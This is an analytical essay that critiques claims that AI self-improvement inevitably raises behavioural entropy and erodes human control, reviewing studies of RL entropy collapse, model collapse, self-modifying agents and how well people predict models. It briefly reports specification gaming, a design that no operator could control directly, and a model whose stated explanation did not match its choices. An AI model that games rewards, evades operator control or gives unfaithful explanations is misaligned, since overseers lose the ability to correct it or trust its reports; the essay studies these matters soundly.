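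How quickly firms delegate work to AI depends on more than its capability. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Even at Anthropic, where AI has probably sped up development a good deal, staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, Infobae reports. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

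Selection can also reduce variety. If eight AI designs have equal market shares, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about which one a randomly chosen customer uses. If one design wins 93 per cent and the others keep 1 per cent each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.56 bits. The winning design may have much wider permissions than its rivals had, so people could face fewer kinds of system, each doing more by itself.

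Competition is a good reason to think AI systems tend to get more freedom when rivals are close and others bear the harm from failures. But this isn't inevitable, because governments and companies can change both conditions. A system with more freedom also won't necessarily do a wider range of things.

### A proposed law of rising entropy

The most ambitious argument is the one from which *Control Entropy* took the form of its rate equation. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, defines "ethical entropy" over a finite list of goals that an AI might be pursuing:

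S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ)

The probabilities describe how strongly the AI's behaviour points to each goal. Fadli claims that S never falls as a network trains by stochastic gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps based on random samples of data), unless people continuously work on alignment. Noise in those steps spreads the probabilities out, and so does "specification gaming", in which a system earns rewards without doing what its designers wanted.

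The law rests on an intuition about volume, which holds for a random walk but not for training. A network with billions of weights has an enormous number of possible settings, and only a tiny fraction of them correspond to the intended goal, so a process that changes the weights at random will almost certainly leave that small region. Nearly all settings are also useless for translating French or writing code, yet gradient descent finds the rare good ones because the training signal points towards them.

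The proof has a similar gap. Fadli splits the change in S into a part due to the training signal and a part due to noise. He says the noise part is always positive on average, while the signal part can be positive or negative depending on how well the training objective matches the intended one. A strong signal towards one goal can therefore outweigh the noise. The claim about noise is also not true in general. Suppose a model is evenly divided between two goals, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and noise shifts it to 60/40 in either direction. Both results have an entropy of 0.67 nats, so the average has fallen. Noise does tend to raise entropy when a model starts out concentrated on one goal, the case that matters most for alignment.

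Ordinary training often concentrates a model's probability on fewer options. A classifier that starts with an even spread over four answers loses entropy as it learns to favour the right one, just as the customer-service agent did when it learned the best action for each case. Policy entropy also often falls during reinforcement learning. A mistaken training objective can concentrate a model just as well on the wrong goal, so this loss of entropy is not always alignment work, even if Fadli could describe learning correct answers that way. He notes that zero entropy means alignment only if the one remaining goal is the intended one.

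Fadli also calculates how much alignment work is enough to keep a model stable:

γ_crit = (λ_max / 2) ln N

N is the number of weights. λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the model's output changes when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. γ here is a rate of work, unrelated to the discount rate above. For a model with 7 billion weights and a λ_max of 1.2, ln N is about 22.67 and the threshold is about 13.6. The paper's values for two larger systems are 29.58 and 37.78, but its formula gives about 29.1 and 37.0.

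By this formula, a model ten times larger with the same λ_max needs only about 10 per cent more work. Fadli sees that as a reason for hope, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Control Entropy* that the necessary work must grow beyond what people can do. The formula also has no term for noise or for the mismatch between the training objective and the intended goal, although Fadli names these as the causes of the drift. A model with neither would apparently need just as much work. Fadli derives the logarithm from an assumption about the effective dimension of the space that training explores, and accepts that this needs a more rigorous justification.

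The paper's evidence comes from numerically solving the law's own rate equation to simulate a 7-billion-parameter model. Fadli did not train or test any such model. He ran the simulation 20 times without alignment work and 20 times with alignment work at 1.5 times the threshold. Entropy started at 0.32 nats, then rose to 1.69 ± 1.08 nats in the runs without alignment work and fell to 0.00 ± 0.00 in the others. Since the equation already contains a term that raises entropy and another that lowers it, the runs could hardly have come out differently.

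In a further set of runs, noise alone raised entropy by 0.80 nats, to 1.12, and specification gaming alone raised it by 0.57, to 0.89. Together they raised it by 1.37 nats, exactly the sum of the two separate rises, as one would expect from an equation that adds them. This doesn't support Fadli's interpretation of the higher combined figure as a sign that the two reinforce each other.

The reported statistics do not fit together either. For 20 runs in each group, if ± means one standard deviation, as the caption to the paper's graph indicates, then

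t = 1.69 / √(1.08²/20) ≈ 7.0

Fadli reports a t-value of 14.2. If ± meant the standard error, t would be about 1.6. A t-value of 7 would still be statistically significant, so the mistake matters less than the test's design. No t-value for these runs could show that real AI systems follow the equation.

The law still supports a narrower claim, that a model's goals can be expected to spread if the model starts out concentrated on the intended goal and noisy updates continue with nothing to hold it there. Fadli concedes that his phrase "statistical inevitability" needs qualification, because formal verification might produce provably aligned systems. The law also concerns any network trained by gradient descent, whether or not its gains in ability help to produce the next ones, so it is no special reason to think that self-improvement must raise entropy.

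## Does self-improvement make behaviour more varied in theory and in measurements?

A system can get better at its task while its entropy falls, so improvement does not have to raise entropy. This happens in a simple case from decision theory, and researchers who train language models see it so often that they treat it as a nuisance.

### An agent can improve until it is fully predictable

Consider a Markov decision process, the kind of finite decision problem that Turner and colleagues used, and give the agent one fixed goal. Let Q*(s,a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that mixes its actions, taking each with probability π(a|s), earns an average of these values, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it:

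Σ π(a|s) Q*(s,a) ≤ max Q*(s,a)

The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking the best action. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general result that if a problem of this kind has an optimal policy, it has a deterministic one, which always picks an action with the highest Q*.

Suppose that in one case the customer-service agent's four actions are worth 10, 4, 2 and 0 points. An agent that picks each with equal probability earns 4 points on average, and its choice has an entropy of 2 bits. Once it has learned to take the best action every time, it earns 10 points and the entropy falls to zero. So the non-decrease assumption does not hold in general for an agent's next action.

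Entropy need not fall steadily. An agent that wrongly refuses every refund also has zero entropy. If training gradually teaches it to grant them, its entropy rises to 1 bit when it grants half of them, then falls back to zero when it grants them all.

Some optimal agents do need randomness. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that this can happen when an agent sees only part of the situation and has no memory. For example, an agent might see that a customer is still unhappy but not remember which of two remedies it has already tried. If it always tries the same one, some customers will never get the remedy they need, but if it chooses at random each time, every customer eventually will. An agent with a memory could alternate between the remedies instead. Randomness can also help against opponents, who can exploit predictable choices such as always playing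 "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. And where two actions are equally good, an optimal agent may still vary between them.

The result also depends on the goal staying fixed, which designers can try to ensure. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts from a small "seed" of human-written code and builds its own models of the world and itself. A prototype learned real-time dialogue by observing people. The designers let the system rewrite much of itself but not the part that managed its motivations, because changing that part might let the system escape their constraints.

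Although the system's motivations were fixed, Nivel and colleagues expected it to act differently when it met the same situation again, because it would have learned something in between. They also wrote that no outside operator could control it directly, and that it would weigh any instruction against its own knowledge. Their design limits the system's goals but leaves it a good deal of freedom in how it pursues them.

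### Reinforcement learning usually narrows a model

To improve a language model's reasoning, developers often have it write several answers to each question and let a program check them. Training then makes the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. The improved model writes the next batch of answers, so its gains feed into further training, but the checker stays the same. Chen and colleagues found this bounded kind of self-improvement in nearly all the work they surveyed.

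In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked policy entropy during this kind of training. They used 11 base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The experiments covered maths and coding problems and four training algorithms. When the researchers did nothing to keep entropy up, it dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling to near zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, on average 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps.

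A simple curve fitted the relationship between performance, R, and policy entropy, H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but apparently not on the algorithm. Performance rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. A fall from 1 nat to 0.5 adds about 1.07a to performance, while a fall from 0.5 to zero adds only 0.65a. The curve reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. Improvement was fairly predictable in the Qwen2.5 runs. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict performance over the next 200, with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

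In their explanation, whether entropy falls depends on which tokens get the reward. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. If training raises the good token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, entropy falls from 0.47 bits to 0.29. But if the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.29, so a model that discovers a good but unlikely move becomes more varied for a time. Cui and colleagues found that the first case dominated throughout training, because the models mostly earned rewards for tokens they already favoured.

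Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern at the level of individual tokens in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they estimated how much each token's update raised or lowered entropy. The updates that lowered it consistently outweighed those that raised it. Policy entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

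### Runs in which entropy holds steady or rises

Cui and colleagues did not claim the pattern was universal, and they acknowledged that other teams had seen different ones. How entropy changes depends heavily on the developers' choices.

One of these is the clipping limit, which restricts how far a single round of training can change a token's probability. Typically, the probability can rise by at most 20 per cent of its old value. This hardly affects a token with a probability of 0.90, which cannot rise by 20 per cent anyway, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. The limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens, whose rise would increase entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the upper limit to 28 per cent when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and entropy then increased during training.

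In another experiment, they measured the model's entropy on 1,000 questions before training and added a reward for variety whenever entropy fell below that level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, kept improving and overtook that of a model trained without the extra reward. So a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy, although entropy usually falls when nobody intervenes.

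The correlation between entropy and performance also differed from test to test. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on maths, the correlation was −0.89 on a coding test, so lower entropy went with better results, but +0.63 on a test of following instructions. On the five maths tests it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. Entropy fell further on the kind of question used in training than on other kinds, so a developer who measures it only on training questions may overestimate how predictable the model has become on other kinds.

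Xu and colleagues stabilised entropy by rescaling the updates. If the entropy-lowering updates in a batch have three times the total effect of the entropy-raising ones, their method halves the entropy-lowering updates and multiplies the entropy-raising ones by 1.5, so that the two cancel. This gave the best results of the methods they compared, across two models and six maths benchmarks. Attempts to control entropy can also let it rise too far. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes successive versions of a search agent in which entropy collapsed in one version and then exploded in the next two.

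These experiments suggest the best argument in this literature for the non-decrease assumption. A model that has stopped trying new things soon stops improving, so a loop that improves for a long time may have to preserve some variety. Developers who want long runs therefore have a reason to prevent collapse. But preserving entropy at its starting level does not raise it, and variety in training need not carry over into use. For example, a company can train a model with varied answers and then set it to always choose the most probable token.

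### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for having low entropy, with no outside check on whether their answers were correct. The paper reports that the models' reasoning improved, which suggests that improvement does not always increase entropy.

The models improved in most cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11 per cent to 27 per cent on AIME 2024, and Mistral-7B rose from 38 per cent to 49 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the format the test required. Rewarding correct format alone raised the Qwen model to 15.6 per cent on AIME, and it raised Llama 3.1's AIME score slightly more than the confidence reward did. Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the same questions they were tested on, without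 seeing the answers, so most of the results show how well a model can adapt to a particular test rather than how well it would do on new problems.

Confidence is a poor basis for reward in the long run, because a confident wrong answer is rewarded as much as a confident right one. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three rewards based on confidence and showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, each one lowers policy entropy. Three base models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often show that a model is reconsidering a step. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

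The two studies disagree about instruction-tuned models, the only type the first study used, possibly because Zhang and colleagues trained on a general set of maths problems and tested mostly on other problems. Whatever the reason, a fall in entropy can accompany either improvement or decline, so an overseer cannot tell from entropy alone which is happening.

### Closed loops and model collapse

When developers train each new model on the output of the previous one, rare cases can disappear and errors can build up over the generations. Researchers call this model collapse. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain it with a small model of the process in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

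If a successor learns its predecessor's distribution perfectly, it is an exact copy, so nothing has improved. In practice, the successor sees only a finite sample. Suppose each generation takes N samples from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. The chance that two random outputs differ, a simple measure of diversity, then shrinks on average by the factor

1 − 1/N

per generation. With 100 samples each time, it loses 1 per cent per generation, and after 100 generations only about 37 per cent of it remains. Eventually the model gives the same output every time.

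Chance determines which output survives, so the entropy depends on what the observer has seen. If the first model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, some later generation will always give the same answer. The entropy is then zero for someone who has tested that generation, because they can be certain of its next answer. It is still 1 bit for someone who has seen only the first generation, because either answer is equally likely to have survived.

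Zenil and colleagues stress that their calculation does not describe neural-network training in general. They also argue that outside correction can prevent the collapse, even if its share of the training shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation mixes a share of a correct reference distribution into the current model. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after t rounds is 1/(t+1) of the original, so 99 rounds remove 99 per cent of it. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. The sample size must also grow fast enough for the corrections to outweigh the random noise.

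The correction can come from sources other than human-written text. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules decide who wins. Proof checkers and software tests can provide similar correction in other fields. Developers can also avoid the degeneration by keeping the original data and adding to it.

This weakens the idea that an AI left to itself must become more and more varied. A loop with no outside correction tends to lose variety and has no built-in tendency to improve. It needs an independent test of success to improve, and its entropy then depends partly on what that test rewards.

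### Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-modifying agents are closer to what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks the parents of later versions from an archive of its variants. Its underlying language models stay frozen, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out. For the same prompt, the next token is therefore exactly as uncertain after the changes as before. The system changes only the surrounding program, which determines the prompts, the tools and the order of work.

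The designers built this process to produce varied agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a continually expanding tree of diverse, high-quality agents. In the successor system, *Hyperagents* (2026), the archive is meant to prevent premature convergence, in which the search settles on a design that no small change can improve, even though much better designs exist. Engineers would not need the archive for this purpose if self-modification always produced more variety on its own.

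A varied archive also doesn't imply a varied product. If the archive holds 64 agents and the system picks one at random, there are 6 bits of uncertainty about which agent will run. If the company deploys only the agent with the best score, there is no uncertainty. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports a test of a version without an archive, which always edits the latest working agent and so has only one current design.

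The modifications themselves may reduce variation. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine trains on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, one of its standing goals is to "solve stochasticity". Its rules choose this goal with a probability of about 19 to 25 per cent. The designers seem to have regarded inconsistent results as a fault to repair. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its early successors, each change responds to one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a method that instead compares results across tasks and family lines to find changes that help in general. If many lines adopt the same successful changes, they may well grow more alike.

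The strongest reason to expect more variety from these systems is that designers keep making more of their parts editable. The agents in *Hyperagents* can change the procedure by which they modify themselves. A fully self-referential system could also change how it selects parents and scores their offspring. The theorem about deterministic policies would then no longer apply, because it assumes a fixed goal. Entropy still might not rise, because a system that can edit its own scoring could settle on a very simple task.

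### Why entropy per token is not enough

Most of the experiments on language models measure entropy per token, averaged over an answer. This hides the length of the answer. A model with an entropy of 0.2 nats per token that writes 500 tokens has a total entropy of

0.2 × 500 = 100 nats

Suppose an improved model has only 0.05 nats per token but works through 20,000 tokens:

0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 nats

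Total entropy has risen even though each step is more certain, as with the customer-service agent that took on longer jobs. So for long tasks, the collapse of policy entropy does not by itself refute the assumption that self-improvement makes behaviour more varied.

The total entropy of an answer probably fell in some of the experiments. Xu and colleagues limited answers from their main model to 3,000 tokens. If "near zero" meant 0.01 nats per token, an answer of that length would have a total entropy of only 30 nats. At the starting level of 0.25 nats per token, any answer longer than 120 tokens would have had more.

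Improvement can also make answers shorter. *CRISP* (2026) trains a language model, without needing correct answers, to learn from a copy of itself instructed to be concise. Over 99 steps, the entropy of Qwen3-14B barely changed, from 0.33 nats per token to 0.32. Its average answer on a set of maths problems shrank from 4,139 tokens to 2,701, and its accuracy rose from 93.0 to 95.2 per cent. Multiplying entropy per token by answer length gives a fall in total entropy per answer from about 1,370 nats to 860. This is a rough estimate, because the entropy comes from the training problems and the lengths from a separate test, but it suggests that the non-decrease assumption can fail even for whole answers.

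The loop was stable only under certain conditions. The copy normally received the model's latest weights every 50 steps. When it received them after every step, accuracy dropped sharply and answers grew longer.

A large total may also consist mostly of differences in wording that don't change the result. To find out how much results change when the work is longer, researchers have to compare the results themselves.

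### Are longer tasks less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made that comparison for mistakes. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time or differently from one attempt to the next. To measure this, they split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is inconsistency between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

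The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain some of this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more inconsistent, although about as accurate.

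Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence on easy questions and more on the hardest, though the increase was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent.

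That share can increase while behaviour becomes more predictable overall. Suppose a small model's error is 0.40, with 50 per cent from variance, and a large model's error is 0.10, with 80 per cent from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, but variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08. The larger model is more consistent, but on the rarer occasions when it goes wrong, it is harder to predict how.

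Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause inconsistency either. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons unusually long on a question has often made a mistake, whereas a larger budget gives it more chance to correct its mistakes. The study did not test this explanation. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent that has already sent a payment cannot average over other attempts.

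The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. All the tasks had a well-defined target except a set of open-ended safety questions, where the researchers could measure variation but not bias. They also warn that a badly chosen training goal could make consistent error dominate as models improve.

### What is left of "non-decreasing"

The assumption is easiest to defend for whole tasks, where total entropy does not fall as long as tasks lengthen by at least the factor by which entropy per step falls. That condition fails when an update makes the system do the same job more briefly or more consistently, and developers routinely pursue both. To keep total entropy from ever falling, every such update would have to bring enough new or longer work to make up the difference, and that depends on what people give the system to do.

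## Does a more varied AI leave people less able to predict it?

Even if every round of self-improvement raised H(A), the overseer's remaining uncertainty, H(A|U), would rise only if the overseer's information grew by less than H(A) did. The algebra in *Control Entropy*'s proof is correct, but the proof depends on a condition that ordinary use of an AI system breaks.

### The proof line by line

Control entropy is H(A|U) = H(A) − I(U;A), so it can fall only if H(A) falls or I(U;A) rises. The non-decrease assumption rules out a fall in H(A). The proof relies on the data-processing inequality to rule out a rise in I(U;A). For example, if Ann tells Bob a story and Bob passes it on to Carol, Carol cannot learn more about Ann's version than Bob knew, unless she also hears from Ann.

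Let A′ be the AI's state after the round. The inequality requires U to affect A′ only through the old state A, so that someone who already knew A would learn nothing more about A′ from U. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, gives the standard proof. It splits the information that U carries about the two states together in two ways:

I(U;A′) + I(U;A|A′) = I(U;A) + I(U;A′|A)

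The condition sets the last term to zero. The term I(U;A|A′) cannot be negative, so I(U;A′) cannot exceed I(U;A). If the condition fails, the same equation gives

change in I(U;A) = I(U;A′|A) − I(U;A|A′)

The first term on the right is the information U gives about the new state beyond what the old state already gave. The second is the information U gave about the old state that is no longer present in the new one. The overseer's information grows whenever the first term is larger than the second.

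The proof also requires that U either stay the same or change without any contact with the AI. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* compares this to two particles that start close together and then move independently, so the position of one can only become a worse guide to the position of the other. If the particles interact, the argument no longer applies.

Overseers and AI systems interact all the time. A new instruction affects the AI's next action directly, without passing through its old state, and a test or a look at the logs changes what the overseer knows. *Control Entropy* includes the operator's chosen action at each decision point in U. So U changes whenever the operator chooses a different action, and if that action has any effect on the AI, the inequality no longer guarantees the result.

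People can also improve their predictions by working through information they already have. Zenil and colleagues stress that the inequality limits how much information data contain, but that representing the data differently or searching them further can make more of that information accessible. Suppose one line in a million-line log shows how an agent treats suspected fraud. An overseer with the file already has the information in Shannon's sense, but can't use it until they find the line.

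The theorem assumes there is no "sustained alignment work". If that phrase covers every instruction, test and observation, the theorem shows little more than that knowledge becomes outdated when nobody updates it. If it covers only deliberate efforts to keep the system on its intended goals, the proof fails for almost any AI that people use.

### An assistant and a scheduler

Suppose an assistant ignores its instructions and picks among four actions at random. H(A) is 2 bits, and the overseer's remaining uncertainty, H(A|U), is also 2 bits. The assistant then improves until it correctly carries out any of 32 equally likely instructions. H(A) rises to 5 bits, but the person who gave the instruction knows what the assistant will do, so I(U;A) is also 5 bits and H(A|U) falls to zero.

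The improvement in the assistant made the difference, even if giving instructions counts as alignment work. The person could have given the same 32 instructions before the improvement, with the same effort, but the assistant would have ignored them.

The assistant doesn't have to obey perfectly either. If it carries out the instruction 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 31 actions, H(A|U) is about 0.96 bits. H(A|U) stays below the original 2 bits as long as the assistant succeeds more than about 76 per cent of the time. A bystander who doesn't know the instruction still has 5 bits of uncertainty, so the improvement that makes the assistant more predictable to its user also makes it less predictable to others.

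Variety can also fall while prediction gets worse. Suppose a program runs eight equally common tasks on a schedule that its overseer knows. H(A) is 3 bits, but H(A|U) is zero because the schedule tells the overseer which task is next. After an update, the program runs only four tasks, still equally often, but it sets its own timing and the old schedule no longer helps predict which task is next. H(A) falls to 2 bits, while H(A|U) rises from zero to 2 bits.

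Higher entropy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for worse prediction. An overseer who used H(A) as a warning sign would have worried needlessly about the assistant and missed that the scheduler had become harder to predict.

### Conservation and heat

*Control Entropy* also makes physical claims. One is that in a closed system of human and AI, the joint entropy H(U,A) stays constant. Since

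H(U,A) = H(U) + H(A|U)

every bit added to control entropy would have to come out of H(U), which the paper interprets as the complexity of the operator's mental state. It connects this with deskilling, in which people lose skills they no longer use.

The equation relates the three quantities at one moment and does not imply that their total stays the same. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd treat a complete closed system as conserving entropy, and they note that a change preserves information only if it is one-to-one, meaning that no two states lead to the same later state. To get such a system, they have to add an environment to the controller and the thing it controls.

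Without that environment, joint entropy can fall or rise, as the two examples show. The assistant's user chooses among 32 instructions, so H(U) is 5 bits throughout. H(A|U) drops from 2 bits to zero, which lowers joint entropy from 7 bits to 5. With the scheduler, joint entropy rises from 3 bits to 5. If U is knowledge of which of the eight tasks is due, H(U) stays at 3 bits while H(A|U) rises from zero to 2.

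Even learning about a system can break the supposed conservation. Suppose the AI's state and the contents of a memory are unrelated and each carry 2 bits of entropy, for a total of 4 bits. Copying the AI's state into the memory leaves a total of 2 bits, because the two now match. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that a measurement like this has to release the excess entropy into a third system. People and computers give off heat to their surroundings, so they do not form a closed system. *Control Entropy* accepts that real systems are open and calls its conservation law an idealization.

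Even in a closed system, lower H(U) would not mean less skill. An expert who always chooses the right response to a problem has less varied behaviour than a novice who guesses.

The paper also describes loss of control as irreversible, citing an information-theoretic second law. But Touchette and Lloyd prove that a controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy further than one that acts blindly, by up to 1 extra bit for each bit it observes. For example, if a switch is equally likely to be on or off, a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone cannot reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty without looking. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is off, the switch always ends up on.

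In *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, Wallace (2023) treats only two parts of the second law as absolute: the limits on converting heat into work and on moving heat from cold bodies to hot ones. Neither limit prevents a supervisor from reading a log and recovering lost information.

The paper's energy requirement comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing information. At body temperature, the minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat. Erasing the paper's weekly allowance of 30 million bits per operator would therefore take at least 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, whereas lifting an apple by a metre takes about 1 joule. Real brains use far more than the minimum, but even a billion times as much would be less than a ten-thousandth of a joule, which is too little to constrain anyone.

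The paper nevertheless recommends handing over authority gradually, to spread out this energy use. But by its own formula, the minimum energy depends only on the levels of control at the start and the end, so it is the same for a gradual handover as for a sudden one. Landauer's principle therefore gives no reason to go slowly, though there may be good psychological reasons to do so.

*Control Entropy* also links loss of control to Fadli's entropy over goals. It claims that people become less able to intervene as an AI drifts from human values, so the two entropies should rise together. Yet one of its three predictions is that two quantities are "anti-correlated". The symbols for these quantities are missing from the online copy. The prediction contradicts the rest of the paper if they stood for the two entropies, but is consistent with it if one stood for the operator's remaining control.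 Neither version holds in general, because an agent that wrongly refuses every refund has drifted from its purpose and is still perfectly predictable.

### How knowledge goes stale

Each round of self-improvement can make people's knowledge of a system out of date, even if the system doesn't become more varied.

Suppose a supervisor has learned which of four actions an agent takes in each of 1,000 kinds of case. Each update changes the action in a random 5 per cent of them, and nobody tells the supervisor which. The supervisor's uncertainty about a given case is about 0.37 bits after one update and about 1.5 bits after ten, out of a maximum of 2. This happens even if the agent uses the four actions equally often throughout. A list of the changes after each update would keep the uncertainty at zero. This is a good reason to provide release notes and repeat tests, especially when updates are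 frequent.

But updates that improve a system are not random, and they can make it easier to predict. Suppose the supervisor knows the company's refund policy by heart, and the agent follows it in 60 per cent of cases and otherwise picks one of three other actions with equal probability. H(A|U) is then about 1.6 bits. If training on the policy raises the agent's compliance to 95 per cent, H(A|U) falls to about 0.37 bits, although the supervisor has neither learned anything new nor done any alignment work. The data-processing inequality does not apply, because the agent and the supervisor have both learned from the same policy.

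Outdated knowledge of an AI is therefore most dangerous when the AI improves in ways its overseers could not have worked out themselves. Overseers who know the right answer can predict a system that nearly always gives it, but this method fails when the system finds answers nobody expected.

### How well people predict AI systems

H(A|U) describes an ideal guesser, who knows the correct probabilities given U. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* shows that entropy is the lowest average penalty a guesser can achieve when the penalty is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. Real people can do worse. If an agent follows a rule 80 per cent of the time, someone who knows this has an average penalty of 0.72 bits. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the agent will follow the rule has an average penalty of 1.34 bits, more than the 1 bit they would get by treating it as a coin toss.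 An improved system might therefore have a lower H(A|U) and still surprise people more, if its successes made them overconfident.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found some evidence of this. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They used nearly 19,000 such judgements to build a statistical model of how people's expectations change, then compared it with the actual performance of eight language models.

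When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it came last with 0.379, although the best model scored only 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people become too optimistic about the largest models after seeing a few of their answers. The study tested expectations about whether a model would succeed, not about which actions it would take, and newer models have long since replaced all eight that it compared. The comparison also used the statistical model's predictions in place of people's own expectations.

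Complexity alone doesn't make a system hard to predict. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

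The researchers expected people to predict a ranking well only if they could readily think of the concept behind it, grasp it as a single idea, and apply it much as the algorithm did. Accuracy was 85 per cent for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent for the rest, where guessing would give 50. People could predict rankings based on writing quality, as judged by GPT-4o, far better than rankings based on a simple count of commas or odd digits. This supports the idea that an AI becomes easier to predict as it gets better at things people already understand. But the algorithms did not change during the experiment, and ranking posts is much simpler than carrying out a long task.

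*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more capable models can be more predictable. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models decisions about kidney-disease tests, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 related questions. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for how likely the model thought an event was, then used that number to predict the other answers.

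For the most capable models, these predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models, which often decided differently when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, also came closest to following the decision rule in its instructions, much as the improved assistant did. However, the observer was a statistical model with many answers to learn from, and all the questions were single decisions, most between two options.

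Separate runs of the same model could also reach different views. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, the reasoning a run had already written accounted for about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case. People may therefore predict a particular run better by reading its reasoning than by studying the model in general.

Models can also explain their answers, which may give overseers new information with little extra effort. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. Five other AI models predicted each model's answer to the second question after seeing its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction.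 For example, closing 30 per cent of the gap would raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent.

Little of the remaining error seems to come from randomness in the models. For Gemma 3 27B, explanations closed 35 per cent of the gap, whereas a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed 91 per cent, so better information could remove most of the remaining error. The proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

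In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

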